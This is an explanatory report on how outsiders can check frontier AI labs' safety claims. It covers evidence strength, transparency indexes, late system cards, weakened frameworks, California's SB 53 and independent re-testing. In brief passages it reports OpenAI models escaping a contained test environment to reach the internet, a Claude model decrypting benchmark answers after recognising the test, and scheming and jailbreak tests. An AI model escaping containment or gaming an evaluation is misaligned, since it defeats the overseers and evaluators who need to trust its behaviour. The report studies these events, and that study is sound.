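# Which AI Lab Safety Practices Outsiders Can Verify

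## What it takes to verify a safety claim

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. The group changes as the technology advances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts a model as frontier AI only while its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Among other safety claims, the labs say that they test models for dangerous abilities, hold back the ones that are too risky and guard their systems against theft. Most of the evidence for these claims is inside the labs themselves.

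A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training, so the checkpoint a tester examines may differ from the one customers later use. Internal deployment is a lab's use of models for its own research and programming, often before any public release.

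Most of what labs tell the public about safety is in two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. A system card is released with a particular model and describes the lab's tests of that model and the safeguards around it.

Several kinds of outsiders might check a lab's safety claims. Users and business customers see little beyond the product. Academic researchers and journalists can probe a released model or talk to staff. Specialist evaluators, such as the American nonprofit METR, test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes by arrangement with the lab. Governments also have their own testing bodies, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, a company has the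 access needed to judge its own safety but also has a stake in the result, and outsiders who may have no such stake usually have too little access.

### What the labs have promised

Labs promise to publish, test their models, let others test them, secure them, spend on safety and hold back. Most of these promises appear in four sets of commitments.

- Under the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, to protect unreleased weights and to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do.
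- Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, from Amazon to China's Zhipu, promised to publish a safety framework and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below set thresholds.
- Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a deployment and eight set conditions for halting development.
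- In September 2026 leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalizing industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

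California has gone further with its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind the law, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A legal duty gives companies more reason to avoid false statements, but someone still has to find out which statements are false.

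### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Verifying a claim means obtaining evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) uses a similar idea, defining verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments. It distinguishes this from formal verification, in which engineers seek a mathematical proof that a technical property holds. Nobody can prove mathematically that a company tested a model with care, so outsiders can only collect evidence and judge how much it should change their confidence in the claim.

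Probability theory has a measure for this, the likelihood ratio. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing the same evidence if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, because it is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false. The further above 1 the ratio is, the more the evidence supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. To update a belief, a reader expresses it as odds and multiplies those odds by the ratio.

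To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader gives even odds that a lab tested its new model properly. The lab then publishes a system card reporting proper testing. If 95% of careful labs would write this, and 80% of hasty labs would too, the ratio is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.19. The odds become 1.19 to 1, and the reader's belief that the lab tested properly rises from 50% to 54%. Suppose the reader instead sees an auditor's log of the tests, which 90% of careful labs but only 10% of hasty ones could show. The ratio is then 9, and the reader's belief rises from 50% to 90%.

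| Evidence (all numbers invented) | Careful labs | Hasty labs | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card reports proper testing | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| System card makes no such statement | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Lab can show an auditor's log | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Lab cannot show one | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |

When nearly every lab makes a statement, its absence is a warning even though its presence is almost no evidence of good work. In the table's example, a missing statement lowers a reader's belief by 30 points, while its presence raises it by only 4. Routine disclosure can therefore be worth demanding even if each document is weak evidence that the work was good.

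A reader's final confidence also depends on their initial confidence. A sceptic who begins at 20% ends at 23% after reading the system card and at 69% after seeing the log. Two readers who start far apart can therefore both read the log correctly and still disagree, though by less than if they had only the system card.

So many hasty labs would write the same thing as careful ones mainly because it costs them little. Brundage and colleagues argue that responsible developers spend more on safety, while less cautious competitors can make similar claims at lower expense. Evidence is stronger when it is harder to produce without having done the work. The ratio of 9 for the auditor's log holds only if hasty labs struggle to produce one. If the auditor compiled the log from summaries that the lab had written, the figure of 10% would have to be raised, perhaps by a lot. For this reason *Frontier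 AI Auditing* grades audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At its lower levels auditors rely on information from the company, and at the highest they can rule out deception on matters of substance.

Vague wording also weakens evidence, because it leaves nothing that could count against the claim. One example of a developer's claim in the 2020 report is a promise to follow data protocols it has already specified, which an inspector could compare with records. Another is a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests, which would be hard to refute with any observation. The White House commitments of 2023 contain both kinds of promise. The companies promised to invest in cybersecurity but named no sum, so almost any budget would satisfy the text. They also promised to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses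 labs, argued in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that a reward program could satisfy this wording while excluding many problems with the models themselves.

The Seoul signatories tried to guard against vagueness by requiring that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Their text also lets thresholds rest on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting of use, and the frameworks that followed differ a good deal in how precisely they define their thresholds. METR found that xAI and the coding company Magic relied heavily on numerical test scores, unlike most others. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility, and its levels depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to a weapons expert. An outsider can contest a score more easily than a phrase, but the score may be a poorer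 guide to danger if the test misses what would matter in a real attack.

### Products, processes and absences

How strong the evidence can get depends partly on what kind of thing the claim is about.

A product is the easiest to check, because the checker can examine it. If a lab claims to have published a framework, a reader can open it. If a lab claims that its released model refuses to help build weapons, a tester can ask the model for that help. But Brundage and colleagues point out that the same checkpoint can behave differently once the company changes its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can use or the rules that route questions between models. A finding about a product may therefore not hold after an update, even if the product's name stays the same.

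A process is harder to verify because it is over by the time anyone asks, and the lab holds nearly all the records and memories of it. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its public reward program. It declared the goal met in October 2026 in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, after comparing an automated system with reward programs it had run from April to September on its biological weapons filters. Anyone can read the goal, its original deadline of January 2027 and the announcement. But to judge whether the internal method matched the public one, an outsider would need both sets of findings and the rule for weighing them. Anthropic chose how to compare the methods and made the comparison itself.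 The announcement is still better evidence than a general assurance of rigorous testing, because the company had set the comparison in advance and could have fallen short.

Outsiders cannot get even that far without the records. A year after the White House commitments, Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that companies claimed to have done comprehensive red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. He said the public knew neither the results nor what the teams had been looking for.

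The hardest claims to verify are that something did not happen, such as that the lab did not train a certain model, use a certain system internally or leave out a test result. The Seoul promise not to develop a model above the threshold is one of these. One counterexample would refute it, but no single piece of evidence can confirm it, because a lab could show an inspector a hundred harmless projects and not mention another. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this the completeness problem, the difficulty of confirming that the company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision process. The problem is serious in practice because a frontier lab runs many checkpoints, research models, partner previews and custom versions. An audit of the flagship product could be accurate and still miss something riskier elsewhere in the company.

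Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an inspector starts at even odds that a lab has no secret training run, searches a tenth of its computers and finds nothing. If there were a secret run, the search would still find nothing nine times in ten. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, which raises the inspector's belief that there is no secret run from 50% to only 53%. If the inspector had searched 95% of the computers and found nothing, the ratio would be 20 and the belief would rise to 95%. The strength of an empty result depends on the share of possible hiding places searched, and an outsider often does not know how many there are.

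Some absences are easy to verify. Anyone can confirm that a published framework lacks a particular clause by reading the whole document. Confirming that a company has not done something is harder, because it requires a complete account of the company's activities. Brundage and colleagues suggest using computing hardware to establish part of that account. Large training runs need a lot of hardware, and a company that cannot account for how it used its machines may be confused about its own activities or may be misleading its auditors. Checks this deep belong to the two highest levels of audit, which Brundage and colleagues judge not yet feasible.

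### Four grades of observability

Verifying a safety claim depends on who can access the evidence as well as on what the claim is about. Facts about a lab's safety work fall into four grades, based on how observable they are.

Anyone can check some facts, such as how Anthropic has changed its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy's page provides past versions alongside the current one, with changes marked in the recent ones. METR's *Published company policies* separately lists nine versions, from September 2023 to the one that took effect in July 2026. In an afternoon, a reader can establish what Anthropic added or dropped, and when, without relying on anyone's summary.

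Skilled testers outside the lab can investigate other facts. For example, they can test whether the filters on a released model stop questions about biological weapons by attacking the filters, and Anthropic's reward program pays them for jailbreaks that work. Such testers have black-box access, which means they can send the model questions and read its answers but cannot look at its weights or inner workings. The work takes expertise, so most of the public has to rely on those who have it.

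Evaluators who have an agreement with a lab can also learn facts about its unreleased models that the public cannot. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let federal officials examine new models before release, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Everyone else learns only what the evaluator is willing and permitted to report, so a reader must judge the evaluator's independence as well as the lab's claim.

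Only people inside the lab know the remaining facts. In 2024 an OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had rushed GPT-4o through internal testing in one week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. Nobody could have discovered this by reading OpenAI's documents or questioning the finished model. A fact's grade can change when an employee discloses it, as it did here.

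A lab can also publish information about its internal practices in a risk report, which argues with evidence that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, describes the review that a model undergoes before internal deployment. Anyone can now read that description, but only people inside the lab know whether staff reviewed a particular unreleased model carefully.

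## What the companies publish about their own safety work

Readers can use published documents alone to check whether a lab released a document it promised, when it did so, whether the document contains what the lab said it would, and whether the lab later changed it. A company can edit a web page without notice, but readers can usually find out what changed and when from archived copies and change logs.

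Published documents are good evidence of what a company says it did, but much weaker evidence that it did the work, or did it well. When they don't mention a test, outsiders can't tell whether the company skipped it or kept it private. In 2024 Stein-Perlman told Transformer that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, an ability that the White House commitments mention. A Meta spokesperson said the company did not test specifically for self-replication, but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be a precursor.

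### Studies that score the companies

Several groups of researchers have scored companies on the public record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that companies kept their 2023 promises. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose about the making, testing and use of their main models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, grades safety practices more broadly in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

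| Study | Design | Highest | Lowest | Meaning of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, 30 yes-or-no indicators | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% | The search found no adequate public evidence |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, 100 indicators | IBM, 95 out of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | The company did not disclose enough |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, 37 indicators, grades from a panel | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F | Poor practice, poor disclosure or both |

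Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House promises into 30 indicators. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had kept that part of the promise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion, so a company's exact score depends partly on judgment. The average score was 53%.

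Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven in private and scored zero on them in this study, so a zero does not mean that the company broke its promise.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% fits the company scores, because the average would be under 21% even if all five companies that scored above zero had met two indicators. A company's silence is especially hard to interpret here, since describing its defenses in full would help thieves. Still, at least one company met each indicator, which suggests that others could disclose more at little risk.

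High scores can mislead as well. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people recognize AI-made sound and images, many of them because they had no models that produce either.

The Transparency Index scores companies only on what they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, gave OpenAI a zero for not naming its largest public datasets. The zero does not mean that OpenAI used none, since it had stated that it trained the models partly on public information from the internet. A company can also earn a point without showing good practice. For example, it can earn the point on the pay and conditions of the people who produce training data by disclosing that it does not know them.

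The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but growing secrecy explains only part of the drop. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and set stricter standards for several of them. The share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Some companies did disclose less. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported the computing power and energy behind its model, but in 2025 it did not.

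Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish the results of risk tests but often leave out the details needed to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers. Outsiders can, however, re-run some of the capability tests.

The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, and gave it to seven experts in AI and governance, who graded companies in six areas and chose for themselves how to weigh the indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful and that it finds it difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It left out spending on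 the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Little was known about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret that. Some found not much to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

To fill some of the gaps, the institute surveyed the nine companies, and five replied. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal deployment, and it reported that the tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. The other companies may have done better or worse, so a company that discloses its practices can draw criticism that silent competitors avoid.

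### Missing and late system cards

Readers can check for a system card on the day a model comes out, whereas an index can take a year to produce. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that the model still had no system card. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google said the release was experimental, and it published a card later that month.

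OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. Readers can date each of these gaps, but the explanations are harder to assess because companies decide which of their own models to call "experimental" or "frontier". Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro an experiment while the public was already using it.

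The practice continued in 2026. On March 5 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, an online post from that month, argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, such as biological research and cyberattacks, and that OpenAI had apparently released it without any safety tests. Anyone can confirm that the card is missing, but the absence of tests is an inference. An edit to the post noted that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked cards since at least o3-pro, which makes an oversight less likely and suggests that OpenAI routinely uses one card for two products.

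*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a dispute over Google's Gemini 3 that depended on which model a product contained. Gallagher wrote it for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that is a party to the argument because it has accused several labs of breaking their commitments. On February 12, 2026, Google updated a mode called Deep Think. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update materially increases performance.

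When asked whether Google had published any evaluations for the Deep Think update, a spokesperson said the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on 3.1 Pro. The scores and dates support that suspicion, but only Google can confirm it.

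### Changes to safety frameworks

A lab can also stay within its framework by changing it. The largest recent change was at Anthropic, which had committed in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if a model reached certain abilities before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026.

Anthropic's staff explained the change openly. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as writing that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky's remark is unusually good evidence about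 what happens inside a lab, because an employee has little reason to invent a weakness in the company's own safety policy. It is also a reason to be more careful with any lab's finding that its model falls just below a threshold.

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Outsiders can see changes to a pledge's text much more easily than any effect on a lab's conduct, because a pledge to pause matters only if a model reaches the threshold.

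xAI kept its threshold but read it narrowly. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI's justification was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model may be a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. Outsiders could catch the mismatch only because xAI had published both a numerical limit and the score.

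### What the law requires companies to publish

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law covers catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company may weaken its framework, but after a material change it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so explanations like Anthropic's are now mandatory.

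Some of the required information goes only to the state. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that these incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. ZwillGen, another law firm, says the public will get only anonymized totals, in annual state reports that begin in January 2027.

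SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the definition includes loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Deception counts only if it greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed one of the year's most serious incidents, in which its models broke out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. The law's reporting duty did not apply to the episode, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

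SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), and the same maximum applies to a company that breaks its framework or fails to publish a required document. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added an exemption for statements made in good faith, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. To qualify, a statement must also have been reasonable in the circumstances.

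The similar laws in New York and Illinois also cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

The European Union's AI Act sets the duties in Europe, and companies can choose to show compliance by following the code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send their framework, and a report on each of their most capable models, to the European Commission's AI Office. The public may see only summaries. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information.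 For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### The allegation that OpenAI broke California's law

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and the Midas Project alleged that the release broke the company's own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) sets out the arguments in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

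OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to get that rating. Its Preparedness Framework at the time called for safeguards against a high-rated model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that its own experts had confirmed this, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

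Critics rejected both parts of the defense. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had the top scores on public tests of independent work. It added that if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

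The Midas Project could build its case entirely from documents that OpenAI had published, which outsiders usually couldn't do before the law existed. A court could decide what the framework's wording meant, but settling the case would also require testing how autonomous the model was, and OpenAI itself lacked a reliable test.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal purposes. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts models into risk tiers. In September the Midas Project made a new allegation that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers for any of the four risks (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The cards did contain ratings under the older Preparedness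 Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulation. Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the cards, but this does not prove that OpenAI never assigned them. In its framework, OpenAI promises to review the tiers when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and staff could have done so without publishing the result. The framework also defines no tiers for manipulation and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The legal question is therefore partly how much of the assessment OpenAI had to publish.

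### Why a penalty makes a statement stronger evidence

Companies used to face few consequences for a false statement in a system card unless someone exposed it. If a regulator can now fine them for one, fewer careless companies should be willing to make false statements, which gives readers more reason to trust what they read in a system card.

In the previous section's invented example, a system card reporting proper testing raised a reader's belief from 50% to only 54%, because 80% of hasty labs would write the same thing. If the threat of a penalty cut that share to 40%, the likelihood ratio would rise from 1.19 to about 2.4, and the same wording would raise the reader's belief to 70%.

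The threat's effect on behavior depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. If one false statement in ten led to California's maximum fine, the expected cost of each would be $100,000. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion. The fine alone is unlikely to deter a company of that size, but an investigation can also damage its reputation and force it to hand over internal records. California's attorney general has already served OpenAI with a subpoena over incidents involving its models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Singer and colleagues argue that California will need stronger capacity to evaluate models. That capacity would also raise the chance of catching a false statement.

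The penalty does little to strengthen vague statements, because a company can easily defend "rigorous testing" as a reasonable description made in good faith. Companies can also reduce their legal exposure by promising less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the legal version as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document is weaker evidence, because the company has chosen not to risk a fine for breaking it.

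## Tests that outsiders run on released models

Once a lab releases a model, outsiders can test it themselves instead of relying on the lab's documents. Most do this through an API (application programming interface), a paid service that sends questions to a model on the lab's computers and returns the answers. Some labs also publish a model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download them and run the model privately.

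### Re-running a published test

To check a published score, a tester first works out which questions and scoring rule the lab used, what instructions and tools the model had, how many attempts it was allowed and how much computing it used on each answer. Companies often leave out such details, as Wan and colleagues found, so the tester may have to guess some of them. The tester then puts the questions to the public model under conditions as close as possible to the original ones, scores the answers and compares the results.

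Two scores can differ by chance even if nothing else does. Statisticians estimate this variation with the standard error. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, then:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score of 10% on 300 questions, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. Two fair tests of that size could easily differ by three or four points, but almost never by 15. A gap that large means the model, the conditions or the questions differed, or that someone reported a score wrongly.

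### OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4

FrontierMath is a test of advanced mathematics created by the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 could solve more than 25% of the problems, when no other model could solve more than about 2%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own results on April 18, 2025, just after the public release. Epoch's score for o3 was around 10%, about 15 points below OpenAI's figure.

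The gap between OpenAI's high score and Epoch's has several innocent explanations. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do much more computing on each problem. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which Dataconomy reports matched Epoch's. The public o3 was also a different version, tuned for chat and product use, and Epoch had updated its question set since December.

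It was also possible that OpenAI had trained o3 on the FrontierMath answers. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of the test, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that Epoch had not been clear enough about its relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3's score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them, though Epoch kept a separate set private for independent testing.

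Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* recounts that Elliot Glazer of Epoch believed the score was legitimate but would not vouch for it before an independent test. A score of 25% would also be surprisingly low for a model that had memorized many of the answers. Epoch's lower result doesn't settle the matter, because either memorizing the old questions or having less computing power would make a model do worse on new ones. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to run the December version on problems OpenAI had never seen, but OpenAI did not release that version.

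In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena. Visitors to that site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Meta's launch text, which Willison reproduces, credited the rating to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

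LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site promised to publish more than 2,000 of the comparisons and to rank the downloadable model too. The downloadable model ranked below older rivals such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. The experimental version had ranked second, but The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that it dropped to fifth when LMArena adjusted for features such as length and formatting.

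Both companies had mentioned the special conditions behind their best scores, so their statements were not necessarily false. But customers could not get the performance they would expect from the headline scores, and outsiders showed this within days or weeks of release.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Outsiders can also test a released model themselves. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API and compared them with four of its own models.

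- **Conflicting instructions:** The Claude models were strong at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret.
- **Jailbreaks:** The Claude models resisted these less well than o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario, however, they matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automated grader.
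- **False statements:** The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of whether models make things up. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers.
- **Scheming:** In tests of whether models deceive or secretly work against their instructions, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall.

In the other half of the exercise, Anthropic found weaknesses in how OpenAI's models handled requests for harmful help. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were more open to misuse than models that reason before answering. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's tests supported its earlier findings about the strength of its reasoning models. Anthropic's tests are better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, because a competitor has little reason to flatter OpenAI.

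The comparison between the companies is less reliable. In one test, OpenAI replayed prompts on Claude that had worked against particular OpenAI models, so the test may have missed other weaknesses in Claude. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions. The companies had also relaxed some safeguards for each other, which an ordinary customer can't arrange. By the time the results came out in late August, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.

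### Why a re-run says little about danger

A released model's safeguards can hide dangerous abilities. If the model refuses to plan a cyberattack, the tester learns that the safeguards stopped that request, but not whether the model could have planned the attack. So evaluators normally switch the safeguards off when they measure hacking ability, which Anthropic describes as standard practice.

A test can also understate a model's ability if the elicitation is weak, meaning that testers do too little to get the model to show the most it can do, for example by giving it better tools, more attempts or more time. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, performance kept improving up to the largest budget it tried, 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos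 Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). A tester with only a hundredth of that budget may judge the model much less dangerous than it is.

Specialist testers can run out of tasks that are hard enough. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on its abilities. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but when the model fails, the tester may just not have tried hard enough.

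Even high scores need checking, because answers to public tests leak onto the internet. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure facts online. In some cases the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Someone who repeated the test might get the same high score because the model decrypted the answers again instead of finding the facts.

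The model may also change between the lab's test and the outsider's, as GPT-4o did when OpenAI repeatedly updated it in ChatGPT. The difference can be large. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a month after Mythos Preview launched, a newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that attack before.

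Re-running tests is least useful for checking what a lab did before release. If a lab says it tested a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, an outsider who tests the finished model will get the same result whether or not the lab ran those tests, so the result is no evidence for or against the lab's claim.

### Models that recognize a test

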